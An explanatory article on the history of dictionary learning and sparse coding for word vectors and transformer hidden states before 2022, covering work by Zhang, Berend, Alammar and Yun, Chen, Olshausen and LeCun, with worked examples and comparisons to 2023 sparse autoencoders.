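# Dictionary learning on transformer activations before 2022, compared with the sparse autoencoders of 2023

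## Sparse dictionaries, word vectors and transformer hidden states

Dictionary learning finds a fixed set of directions, called the dictionary, such that a weighted sum of a few of them comes close to each vector in the data. Neuroscientists used the method on images in the 1990s, and computational linguists later applied it to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. From 2020 a few researchers applied it to the inside of transformers, the neural networks behind BERT (a language model that Google released in 2018) and current chatbots. A transformer represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers that no one can read directly. If the directions in a dictionary match things a person can name, such as the past tense or hospitals, people can at least partly interpret those lists.

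Dictionary learning on transformer activations drew wide attention in 2023, when researchers trained sparse autoencoders (small neural networks that learn a dictionary and predict the weight of each entry in one pass) on language models. Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun had published a dictionary for BERT in 2021, and the mathematics was older. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, trace sparse autoencoders directly to decades of sparse coding. How far the 2023 papers went beyond the earlier ones depends on their algorithms, the layers they studied and their evidence that the learned directions are meaningful.

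### The sparse coding model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, wrote the model in a form that two of them, Chen and Olshausen, later carried over to BERT:

x = Φα + ε, with no entry of α below zero

The vector x is the list of n numbers to be described. The dictionary Φ (phi) is a table with n rows and d columns, and each column is one direction. The sparse code of x is α (alpha), a list of d weights that are nearly all zero. The difference between x and the weighted sum of the directions is ε (epsilon), which is modeled as small random noise. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more directions than the vectors have dimensions (d larger than n). Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 directions for 300-dimensional vectors.

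The weights cannot be negative, so each one measures how much of a direction is present. If weights could be negative, one direction could represent two opposite meanings, one with positive weights and the other with negative weights. The directions themselves can contain negative numbers.

An overcomplete dictionary can rebuild the same vector in endlessly many ways, so the model needs a rule for choosing among them. The rule is to make this quantity as small as possible:

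½‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

The first term is half the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. In the second term, ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, which for non-negative weights is their sum, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of weight. A higher λ gives sparser codes and a worse fit. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 1 and settled on 0.5.

For example, a dictionary in two dimensions might contain the unit-length directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, for a total weight of 2.8. It also equals 2 times the third, for a total weight of 2. Both reconstructions are exact, so the first term of the objective is zero and only the penalty differs. At λ = 0.5, the penalty is 1.4 for the two-direction code and 1.0 for the one-direction code, so the one-direction code has the lower objective.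 Mixtures of the two codes, such as weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, also reconstruct the vector exactly, and their penalties fall in between.

The penalty has to count the weights themselves rather than their squares. With squares, the two pure codes would each have a penalty of 4 and the mixture only 2, so the minimum would keep all three directions active. However, summing the weights also shrinks them. At λ = 0.5, the true minimum in this example puts a weight of 1.5, not 2, on the third direction, because the last half unit of weight would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. Codes from this objective therefore tend to understate how strongly a direction is present.

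The example took the dictionary Φ as given, but in practice the algorithm must learn it together with the codes. In each round of training, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 word vectors, held the dictionary fixed and solved for the codes with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that converged within about 500 steps. They then held the codes fixed and moved the dictionary one step towards a better reconstruction. Each of these two problems is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one. The joint problem is not convex, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries. They capped the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise the algorithm could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the weights. The 200,000 rounds took two to three hours on a single consumer graphics card.

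### Hidden states and their coordinates

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token from that token's vector and those of other tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, called a contextualized word embedding in the 2021 BERT paper. Because each layer adds to the running vector, researchers after 2021 began calling it the residual stream, and hidden states are its values after successive layers. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan", but after a few layers its hidden states in the two phrases differ because the layers have added information from the neighbouring word.

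*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a short argument against expecting each coordinate of a hidden state to represent a single concept, such as plural nouns or animals. The argument is stated for word vectors. If every word vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and the weights applied to those vectors are multiplied by the inverse, M⁻¹, the two multiplications cancel. The model makes exactly the same predictions as before, but each coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones. For example, if a model kept "plural" and "animal" on separate axes, a rotation by 45 degrees would make both axes mix the two, and no test of the model's behaviour could detect the change. Elhage and colleagues call a basis non-privileged when nothing about the computation singles out its axes, and they count the transformer residual stream among their examples.

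The argument fails for the middle of a transformer's feed-forward blocks (its MLPs), where each coordinate passes separately through an activation function. With a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, an arbitrary M would change the result. These coordinates, called neurons, could therefore have meanings of their own, though many respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and interventions on it affect behaviour tied to both.

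Interpreting hidden states therefore requires looking for directions. A researcher who already has gender in mind can get a gender direction by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man". Dictionary learning produces candidate directions without researchers having to choose the concepts in advance.

### Dictionaries for word vectors

The method's best-known early success was in vision. Bruno Olshausen and David Field reported in *Nature* in 1996 that learning a sparse code for small patches of natural photographs produces directions that look like short, oriented edges, much like the patterns that excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Edges were not built into the algorithm. Their 1997 paper dealt with overcomplete dictionaries. Later users of the method had the 1996 result in mind as a precedent when they moved from pixels to words.

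Programs such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) represent words as vectors, placing words that appear in similar contexts close together. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) converted four sets of such vectors into sparse codes with over 90% of the entries at zero. They expanded the GloVe vectors from 300 dimensions to 3,000. They penalized the sum of absolute weights and tried both signed and non-negative codes. The signed codes raised the average score on seven language tasks from 71.0 to 75.2.

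They measured interpretability with a word intrusion test. A judge sees four words that rank highest on one dimension, mixed with a fifth from its lower half, and has to pick out the fifth. Three judges worked through 100 such sets for the original vectors and 100 for the sparse codes. Their average accuracy was 57% on the original vectors and 71% on the sparse codes, a moderate gain, and agreement between judges rose from 70% to 77%. Even on the original vectors, the judges did much better than the 20% expected from guessing, presumably because words with similar uses lie close together and so score alike on any axis. An earlier study by Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) found a much wider gap on a different kind of word vector. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2012 figures as 46% before sparse coding and 92% after.

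Berend used sparse codes of word vectors to tag parts of speech in *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling* (2016). He represented each 64-dimensional vector as a sparse combination of 1,024 directions, then kept only which directions were active and the signs of their weights. A standard tagger using only these features averaged 94.4% accuracy across 12 languages, so the active directions and their signs carry a good deal of grammatical information. Berend later applied the same approach to BERT.

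These studies treat the weighted sum as a convenient description, but Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that it reflects how word vectors form. They proved, under a simplified statistical model of how text arises, that the vector for "tie" is approximately the average of the vectors its senses (the garment, the drawn match and so on) would have if each were a separate word, weighted by how often each sense occurs. To test this, they picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for each invented word. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the trained GloVe vector and the predicted average was 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match in direction). It was 0.77 when the replacements covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

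The theorem does not identify the senses of any real word, because a single vector can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues addressed this by making all words share one dictionary of about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse. They limited each word to five atoms instead of using a sparsity penalty. The five atoms for "tie" are near words for clothing, league seasons, scorelines, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last is a mistake, which they say is often true of the final atom or two. They chose 2,000 after running the algorithm from several random starts and finding that most atoms recurred, which is some evidence that the atoms reflect structure in the data. Most weights were also non-negative, although the algorithm did not require this. In a test where the program had to pick a word's true senses from a list of 20, it recovered 75%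 of them, and 65% of its picks were right. Non-native speakers of English did about as well.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to the later work on transformers. They applied the non-negative model to 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and named each of the 1,000 directions, which they called "word factors", by reading the words with the largest weights on it. The vector for "apple" had four main factors, which they labelled technology, fruit, dessert and organism. "King" had a bedding factor (as in king-size) in vectors trained on a general web crawl, but not in vectors trained on Wikipedia, where the word rarely appears in text about mattresses.

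They also found that adding 4 times the "female" factor to the vector for "king" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen", and that subtracting 4 times a "military" factor from "soldier" led to "man". They used a multiplier because word vectors had an average length of 7.2 and factors a length of 1. Such arithmetic is stronger evidence for a factor's name than a list of words, since a wrongly named direction should not move vectors to the right place, but they published only eight selected examples and no failure rate. Their claim that fewer than 10% of the factors were unidentifiable is also weakly supported, because they named the factors themselves, knowing what they hoped to find, without outside judges of the kind Faruqui and colleagues had used. Their one systematic test was on word analogies ("slow" is to "slower" as "good" is to what?). Requiring an answer to have a high weight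 on the relevant group of factors raised accuracy with GloVe from 72.7% to 78.0%.

All of this work is limited because word2vec and GloVe give each word one vector whatever its context. A dictionary can show that "apple" has a fruit part and a technology part, but the word's code is the same in a recipe and in a stock-market report. Arora and colleagues needed a separate step, using the vectors of the surrounding words, to guess the sense in a given passage. A transformer's hidden state already depends on the passage, so a word's code can differ between occurrences. Transformers also provide one vector for each token of text at each layer, rather than one for each word in a vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues named transformers as the next step and mentioned preliminary results without showing them. Klindt and colleagues credit the 2019 paper with applying sparse coding to contextual embeddings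 from models like BERT, but all of its published results are on context-free vectors.

### Two meanings of "superposition"

Arora and colleagues wrote that word senses lie in "linear superposition" inside a word vector, and Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun used the same phrase in the subtitle of their 2021 paper. In both cases it means a weighted sum. Klindt and colleagues quote a similar definition by Paul Smolensky from 1990, under which a network uses superposition if its representation of "A and B" is the sum of its representations of A and of B, however many things there are to represent.

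Since September 2022, "superposition" has mostly had a narrower meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published on the 14th of that month by Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, defined it as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is roughly a property of the input to which a large enough network would devote a neuron. Two features on perpendicular axes form a weighted sum, so they are in superposition in Smolensky's sense but not in the 2022 sense. Three features in two dimensions are in superposition in the 2022 sense, because at least two of them cannot be perpendicular.

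Their experiments train a tiny network to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. The network compresses the input x with a matrix W, expands it with the transpose Wᵀ, and corrects the result with a bias b and a ReLU, so the output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The inputs are synthetic, and the experimenters choose the probability that each feature is zero.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the network stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1. If only the first is present, the stored number is 1, the expansion gives (1, −1), and the ReLU removes the negative entry, leaving the correct answer (1, 0). The second feature alone works the same way. If both are present at full strength, they cancel to 0 and the network loses both. Whether sharing the dimension is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. If each feature is present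 in 10% of inputs, independently of the other, both occur together in only 1%, whereas giving the whole dimension to one feature would lose the other in the 10% of inputs where it appears.

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and its strategy changed as the features became rarer. When all features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more than two. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used similar toy models and found that the degree of superposition also varied with weight decay, a common training penalty on large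 weights.

The paper showed that superposition in the narrow sense occurs in small ReLU networks on artificial data, but described what would carry over to real networks as very unclear. It did not claim to originate the idea, which earlier interpretability papers had suggested. An overcomplete dictionary for a real model does not settle whether superposition occurs there. Zhang and colleagues had 1,000 directions in 300 dimensions because they chose that number, and a good fit with so many directions is compatible with superposition but does not prove it.

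The 2022 paper did give a reason to want such dictionaries. If a network represents features in directions that don't align with its neurons or coordinates, researchers have to find those directions. Elhage and colleagues listed this as one of three ways to deal with superposition, alongside training models without it and combining the two approaches. They described finding the directions as a fairly standard sparse coding problem, but worried about its size. For a large language model, they imagined a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer it described.

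## Two early factorisations: Berend's BERT word senses and Ecco's neuron factors

Two years before Elhage and colleagues described the search for directions as a sparse coding problem, Gábor Berend and Jay Alammar had separately factorised transformer activations on a smaller scale. Berend, a computational linguist at the University of Szeged in Hungary, learned an overcomplete dictionary for BERT's hidden states and used it to tell word senses apart more accurately. Alammar, who writes illustrated guides to machine learning, split the neuron activations of a small GPT-2 model into a few groups and displayed them over the text to explore what the model does with a given passage.

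### Word senses from sparse codes

In word sense disambiguation, a program decides which meaning each word has in a given sentence. The possible meanings usually come from WordNet, a database of English whose entries are senses rather than words. The training data come from texts such as SemCor, in which people have labelled words with their WordNet senses. Labelling is slow, so many senses have few examples. BERT helps because its hidden state for a word depends on the sentence. In 2019 Daniel Loureiro and Alípio Jorge averaged the hidden states of all labelled examples of each sense, then gave each new word the sense with the nearest average.

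Berend replaced the averages with sparse codes in *Sparsity Makes Sense*, which appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2020, a few months before the BERT dictionary of Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun. *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD* (Berend, 2022) described the method again, with the same dictionary size and penalty, and gave results layer by layer. Its English model was BERT-large, which has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. Each run used one of the last four layers, which earlier studies had found the most useful for meaning. The labelled data were SemCor plus WordNet's definitions and example sentences. Where BERT splits a word into several tokens, Berend averaged their hidden states to get one vector per word.

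Berend first learned the dictionary without sense labels, using the same objective and constraints that Zhang and colleagues had applied to word vectors. He used SPAMS, an existing library for dictionary learning, to learn 3,000 directions, about three for each dimension of the hidden state. He set the penalty λ to 0.05. This value is not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 0.5, because the effect of λ depends on the length of the vectors.

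The labels come in at the next step, which links directions to senses. For every labelled word, the program checks which of the 3,000 weights are above zero. It counts how often each sense occurs together with each active direction and compares the count with what chance would produce:

PMI(s, j) = log [ p(s, j) / ( p(s) p(j) ) ]

Here p(s) is the share of labelled words that have sense s, p(j) is the share for which direction j is active, and p(s, j) is the share for which both are true. The result, called pointwise mutual information, is zero if the sense and the direction are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than chance predicts.

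For example, suppose 1,000 labelled words include 20 cases of "bank" in the financial sense and 20 in the river sense. Direction A is active for 50 of the 1,000 words, so we would expect one active case in each group of 20 by chance. If A is active for 8 of the financial cases and 1 of the river cases, the ratios are 8 and 1, and the scores (with logarithms to base 2) are 3 and 0. Direction B is active for 100 words, so we would expect two active cases in each group. If B is active for 2 financial cases and 8 river cases, its scores are 0 and 2. This example leaves out the weighting in Berend's counts.

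To classify a new word, the program computes its sparse code from the fixed dictionary. For each sense, it multiplies the weight of every active direction by that direction's score for the sense and adds up the results. It then chooses the sense with the highest total, without anyone having to read or name the directions. If a new occurrence of "bank" has a weight of 0.5 on A and 0.6 on B, the financial sense gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the river sense gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The program chooses the financial sense even though B has the larger weight, because A is stronger evidence for the financial sense than B is for the river sense.

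### Berend's results

In the 2020 paper, Berend reported an aggregated F-score of 78.8 out of 100 over five standard benchmarks. The F-score combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of all cases it gets right. He also applied the method to part-of-speech tagging on four treebanks (collections of sentences with grammatical labels) and reported a significant improvement over dense vectors, which are the hidden states without sparse coding.

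The follow-up compared dense vectors with sparse codes on English. It tested BERT-large and XLM-R, a 24-layer model trained on many languages, and used Loureiro and Jorge's nearest-average method for the dense vectors.

| F-score in English | Layer 21 | Layer 22 | Layer 23 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, dense vectors | 74.39 | 74.87 | 74.45 | 73.58 |
| BERT-large, sparse codes | 77.45 | 77.60 | 77.86 | 76.21 |
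| XLM-R, dense vectors | 69.29 | 67.87 | 67.48 | 64.50 |
| XLM-R, sparse codes | 74.51 | 74.50 | 74.26 | 70.06 |

Sparse codes scored about 3 points higher than dense vectors with BERT and 5 to 7 points higher with XLM-R, and they did better at every layer. However, some of the gain may come from the scoring rule, because the dense system compares a word with an average, while the sparse system adds up scores from a table of co-occurrences. Running the nearest-average method on the sparse codes would help to separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the dictionary.

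The main experiment in the follow-up applied English sense labels to 17 other languages, and the average F-score rose from 62.0 to 68.5. For each language, such as Hungarian, Berend fitted a linear map from the hidden states of that language's BERT to those of the English model, using pairs of translated words in translated sentences. He then computed sparse codes for the mapped states with the English dictionary. He attributed about 5 points of the gain to using a separate model for each language instead of one multilingual model, and 1.5 points to sparse coding. This split depends on which change is made first. Sparse coding alone raised the multilingual model's average from 62.0 to 66.0, and switching to separate models then added 2.4 points. With separate models, sparse codes beat dense vectors in 16 of the 17 languages and scored less than a tenth of a point lower in Danish.

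A dictionary learned from English hidden states that still works on Hungarian or Japanese ones probably reflects more than the spelling of English words. But the dense vectors also transferred between languages, and much of the dictionary's success is therefore due to how similar the models' hidden states already were.

Berend's tests covered a large inventory of senses, whereas Yun and colleagues' 2021 paper measured disambiguation on a single word. Berend's results are good evidence that the set of active directions carries information about word meaning, but much weaker evidence that each direction has a meaning of its own. The score for a sense is a sum over all active directions, and one direction can count towards hundreds of senses, so the system could be accurate even if no single direction made sense to a person. Berend also did not claim that BERT uses these directions when it predicts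 words. To test that, he would have had to change a hidden state along one direction and measure how BERT's predictions changed.

### Ecco's neuron factors

Alammar instead studied the neurons in the middle of the transformer's feed-forward blocks. They outnumber the coordinates of the hidden state because each block expands a token's vector before compressing it again. The main model in Alammar's interactive article *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models* (2020) is DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2 with six layers and 3,072 of these neurons in each, so a single token produces 18,432 activations. Most are near zero, and Alammar found it difficult to learn anything from plots of them, even after clustering the neurons.

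He turned to non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which Chris Olah and colleagues had recommended in 2018 for image networks. The method starts with a table V that has one row for each neuron and one column for each token in the text. It looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to V:

V ≈ WH, with no entry of W or H below zero

Each column of W is a factor, a group of neurons, each with a strength. Each row of H records how active one factor is at each token. For example, suppose that on the text "1 , 2 ," one neuron has activations of 2, 0, 2, 0, a second has 0, 3, 0, 3, and a third has 1, 1, 1, 1. Two factors that share the third neuron reproduce these activations exactly. The number factor is active on the digits and includes the first neuron with strength 2 and the third with strength 1. The comma factor is active on the commas and includes the second neuron with strength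 3 and the third with strength 1.

Alammar had first tried principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce many dimensions to a few. Its components can have negative values, which are hard to interpret as neurons firing. NMF produces only non-negative factors, but its input must also be non-negative, and GPT-2's activation function can output small negative numbers. The *NMF* class in Ecco, the open-source library that Alammar released with the article, sets these to zero before it fits the factors.

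In his simplest example, which is close to the one above, he had DistilGPT2 continue the sequence "1, 2, 3" and asked for two factors across all six layers. One was active when the model produced numbers and the other when it produced commas. The number factor drew on 5,449 neurons and the comma factor on 8,542. They shared 4,365, or four-fifths of the neurons in the number factor. With five factors, the number factor split into three, for the start, middle and end of the sequence. Another was active on the commas, and the last only on the first token of the text.

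A passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* gave more varied results. Alammar fitted ten factors to the first layer alone. He identified factors for pronouns, auxiliary verbs, linking verbs, other verbs, commas, and nouns with their adjectives, along with several for different stretches of the passage. The factor for other verbs was also active on "suffer", the first part of the noun "sufferings". With eighteen factors, some began to respond to adverbs and word fragments. With still more, some began to respond to single words such as "nothing" and "man".

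### How NMF relates to an overcomplete dictionary

NMF has the same basic form as the sparse coding model. Each column of V is a vector x, the factors in W are the dictionary Φ, and the matching column of H contains the weights α. Both write a vector as a weighted sum of learned directions with nonnegative weights, but NMF also requires the directions themselves to be nonnegative. NMF therefore suits neuron activations, which are mostly positive, but not hidden states, whose coordinates can be positive or negative.

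The biggest difference is the number of directions. Berend used about three directions for each dimension. Alammar's examples use between 2 and 18 factors for thousands of neurons, so his dictionary is far from overcomplete. It summarises the activations and cannot separate thousands of concepts that share the same neurons. Ecco's code also adds no penalty on the weights. Many weights still end up close to zero because positive contributions cannot cancel out, but the objective does not limit how many factors are active on a token.

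Alammar also fitted new factors for each text, whereas Zhang and colleagues and Berend each used one dictionary for the whole dataset. A pronoun factor from Dostoevsky is a different list of neuron strengths from any factor fitted to another passage, and researchers cannot look up its strongest examples in a large body of text. A single text has few tokens, so the number of factors also has to stay small. If there were as many factors as tokens, NMF could rebuild the table perfectly by giving each token its own factor, without finding any pattern that tokens share. Ecco uses ten factors by default and never allows more factors than tokens.

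These limits weaken the examples as evidence. Two factors that separate numbers from commas are unsurprising in a text that contains little else. Alammar named the factors using the same text he had fitted them to, so he had no new text to check the names on. The code always uses the same random seed, so repeating a run gives the same factors but doesn't show whether different starting values would. The factor for the first token is the best supported, because it appeared in separate fits to the number sequence, some XML and the Dostoevsky passage.

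Alammar cautioned that the factors tied to the beginning, middle or end of a passage might respond directly to the model's signal for word order or to something that the attention part of the layer had added, and said this needed further work. *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021), the paper on the library, presents visualisation as a starting point for hypotheses that researchers can test and falsify. Its one systematic measurement did not involve the factors. Alammar trained simple classifiers to predict parts of speech from BERT's activations, and they reached up to 94.6% accuracy on the feed-forward neurons and 94.9% on the hidden states. The neurons therefore contain grammatical information, which makes a pronoun factor plausible, but the result does not test any particular factor.

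Later researchers fitted similar factorisations to more than one text. *COCKATIEL* (2023) applied NMF to the last layer of text classifiers, using many excerpts that a classifier had assigned to the same class, so that they shared one set of concepts. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) used semi-non-negative factorisation, which keeps the weights non-negative but allows negative numbers in the directions. It found that related concepts, such as the days of the week, share a core group of neurons and differ in a few others. Alammar's number and comma factors also shared most of their neurons, although he did not investigate why.

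### Other precedents

Sparse coding of a neural network's internal vectors predates transformers. In 2016 Gabriel Goh applied it to an image-captioning system and to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) applied it to the sentence vectors of a simple autoencoder and found the sparse versions much easier to interpret, though moderately lower in quality. Sparse autoencoders were also used for language before 2023. Klindt and colleagues list a 2017 study in which Subramanian and colleagues trained one on word2vec and GloVe vectors, which ignore context, and scored higher on the word intrusion test than Faruqui and colleagues had.

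*Sparse associative memory based on contextual code learning for disambiguating word senses* (Sobroza, Kim-Dufor and colleagues, 2019) turned the representations of pretrained transformer language models into compact codes, to save memory and make the representations easier to interpret. The method is supervised, so sense labels shape the codes, whereas Berend's dictionary is fixed before any labels are used. The paper is a precedent for sparse codes of contextual vectors, but not for discovering directions without labels.

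Lassance, Formal and Clinchant came closer to the 2023 architecture in *Composite Code Sparse Autoencoders for first stage retrieval*, though their paper dates from April 2022. They trained a one-layer encoder and a linear decoder on BERT-based vectors that each represented a whole document. The encoder divides its output into groups and sets exactly one entry in each group to 1 and the rest to 0. A search engine can then index each document by its active entries and find it quickly. Without an extra penalty to spread documents evenly across the entries, the network left most of them unused. The researchers wanted fast search and did not try to interpret the entries.

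Berend's work is the clearest example before 2021 of an overcomplete dictionary for a transformer's hidden states, but it is easy to miss. Klindt and colleagues omit it from their table of earlier sparse-code studies, which they describe as non-exhaustive. The table's only transformer study from before 2023 is by Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun.

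## How Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun built a dictionary for BERT in 2021

Berend trained each of his dictionaries on a single layer of BERT. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues learned one dictionary from all the layers together so that they could follow the same direction from the first layer to the last. They called each direction a transformer factor.

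Yun and colleagues wanted to supplement probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from the hidden states. They argued that most probing tasks are too simple to reflect what a model can do, and that a probe can only look for structure researchers already know about. It is also hard to tell from a probe where in the network the model learns that structure. A dictionary needs no labels, and one that covers every layer can show where a direction first becomes active.

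### Pooling the layers

Yun and colleagues used a lowercase version of BERT base, the smaller of Google's two original BERT models. It has 12 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 768 numbers. They left the model's weights unchanged and ran text through it to collect a hidden state for every token after each layer. Some of these vectors represent fragments of words, whereas Berend had averaged the vectors for each word's fragments into one. Yun and colleagues then pooled the vectors from different layers into one data set. With all 12 layers, a passage of 100 tokens would contribute 1,200 vectors.

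Their reason for pooling was BERT's skip connections, the links through which each layer adds its update to the running vector. If x⁽⁰⁾ is a token's starting vector and u⁽ˡ⁾ is the update from layer l, the hidden state after layer l is

x⁽ˡ⁾ = x⁽⁰⁾ + u⁽¹⁾ + u⁽²⁾ + … + u⁽ˡ⁾

Suppose layer 3 adds a direction that marks "left" as a verb. That direction should still be part of the sum after layer 9, so one dictionary entry can describe it at both layers. With a separate dictionary for each layer, researchers would have to work out which entries correspond across layers.

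In BERT this sum is only approximate, because after each addition BERT rescales the vector to a standard size, then multiplies each coordinate by one learned number and adds a second. These operations can turn a direction slightly, so an early contribution may point a different way several layers later. Yun and colleagues reported that their experiments supported the idea of a running sum, mainly because each factor's strength changes fairly smoothly from layer to layer.

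Their formula pools every layer from the first to the last, but they may have used only half of them. credwood, a programmer who adapted their code for GPT-style models, wrote in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that Yun and colleagues took every other layer in practice. This fits the examples in their paper, which come from layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They did not define layer 0, so anyone repeating the work would have to choose between the vectors before the first layer and, if the count starts from zero, the output of the first layer.

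In describing their method, they also do not name the text they used. The passages they printed have the unusual hyphen marks and rare-word placeholders found in WikiText, a public collection of Wikipedia articles, so that is probably the source. credwood noticed that the "sentences" are stretches of text cut to a certain length, often starting or ending mid-sentence.

### The training loop

Yun and colleagues reused the non-negative model, the objective and the alternating training that Zhang and colleagues had used for word vectors. In each of 200,000 rounds, they drew 200 hidden states from the pool, solved for the codes, then updated the dictionary by one step, keeping the length of each column at 1 or less.

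They tried values of λ from 0.03 to 3 and used 0.27 for the published results, without explaining the choice. This value applies when the squared error has a ½ in front of it. Another of their appendices leaves out the ½, which would halve the effect of the same λ.

They computed the codes with FISTA, an algorithm that Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009 and that Zhang and colleagues had also used. Each iteration moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the reconstruction error, subtracts a fixed amount from every weight, and sets any negative weight to zero. To converge faster, FISTA starts later iterations slightly beyond the latest estimate, in the direction the weights have been moving.

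The earlier word-vector example shows how this produces a sparse code. The directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector is (1.2, 1.6), and λ is 0.5. Starting from zero with a step size of ½, the first iteration gives weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75. The second gives 0.30, 0.525 and 0.80. The first two weights eventually reach zero, and the third settles at 1.5, the minimizing value given earlier. With BERT's hidden states, FISTA usually converged within 300 iterations, but Yun and colleagues ran 1,000 to avoid numerical problems.

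The dictionary step gives frequent words less weight, because words such as "the" turn up so often in random draws that they would otherwise dominate the dictionary. Yun and colleagues wanted every word in the vocabulary to contribute equally, so they scaled the error for a token of frequency f by 1/√f, which multiplies its squared error by 1/f. If "the" is 10,000 times as frequent as "hospice", it appears in 10,000 times as many draws, but each draw counts for 1/10,000 as much, so the two words have the same total weight in training. This weighting is unnecessary when computing the codes, because FISTA solves for each one separately.

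The formula in the appendix does not quite express this. In it, the dictionary step minimises

½‖X − ΦΩA‖²

The columns of X are the 200 hidden states, the columns of A are their codes, and Ω is a diagonal matrix of the values 1/√f. Ω has one row for each hidden state, but Φ has one column for each factor, so they generally cannot be multiplied. The dimensions do match in ½‖(X − ΦA)Ω‖². This version also agrees with credwood's account, in which the code weights each token's error by the inverse of the token's frequency.

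Yun and colleagues updated the dictionary with an approximate second-order method. Ordinary gradient descent uses the same step size for every direction, whereas a second-order method adjusts each step according to how sharply the error curves as that direction changes. The curvature is greatest for directions with large weights in the batch, so these get smaller steps, and directions with small weights get larger ones. To reduce computation, they kept only the diagonal of the large table of second derivatives that the exact method requires. They found that this usually converged much faster.

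The 200,000 updates took about two days on one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. Each update used 200 hidden states, so training used about 40 million vectors in total, counting any repeats. Zhang and colleagues had run as many updates in a few hours, but with half as many vectors per batch, fewer than half as many dimensions, and about half as many FISTA iterations. Two days on one card is little computing for a research laboratory, but credwood lacked the computing resources to train dictionaries for GPT models.

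### How many factors the dictionary has

Repeating the work also requires the number of factors, m, which Yun and colleagues did not give. They wrote only that the dictionary is typically overcomplete, which for BERT base would mean more than 768 factors.

However, readers can look up 532 factors online, numbered 0 to 531. If these are the whole dictionary, it is not overcomplete. The paper's figures and tables do not show whether there are more, because the highest-numbered factor in them is 322.

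The full dictionary may have been larger than the 532 factors on display. Researchers usually choose a round number, as Zhang and colleagues and Berend did, so the 532 could be what was left after Yun and colleagues removed factors that were rarely or never active. With Zhang and colleagues' ratio of directions to dimensions, they would have had about 2,560 factors. "Non-overcomplete" therefore accurately describes the factors on display but may not describe the dictionary they trained.

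A dictionary's size limits what it can represent. Weighted sums of 532 directions cannot reach every point in a space of 768 dimensions, so some reconstruction error would be unavoidable however many factors were active. If BERT has more features than dimensions, as the 2022 sense of superposition implies, 532 directions also could not give each feature its own entry. The intended size is clear in later work. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) deliberately expanded the hidden states of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet into a longer list of features, and the smallest of their three dictionaries had about a million.

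### The importance score

With one dictionary for all layers, Yun and colleagues could compare the strength of a factor at different depths. They defined the importance score of factor c at layer l as

I_c⁽ˡ⁾ = the mean of the 1,000 largest weights of factor c at layer l

Plotting this score against the layers gives a curve for each factor. For example, if the score used only the three largest weights, a factor with weights of 9, 8 and 7 at layer 2 and 4, 3 and 2 at layer 10 would score 8 at layer 2 and 3 at layer 10. If its score peaked at layer 2, it would count as an early factor. A factor whose score rose from 1 at layer 2 to a peak of 7 at layer 10 would count as a late one.

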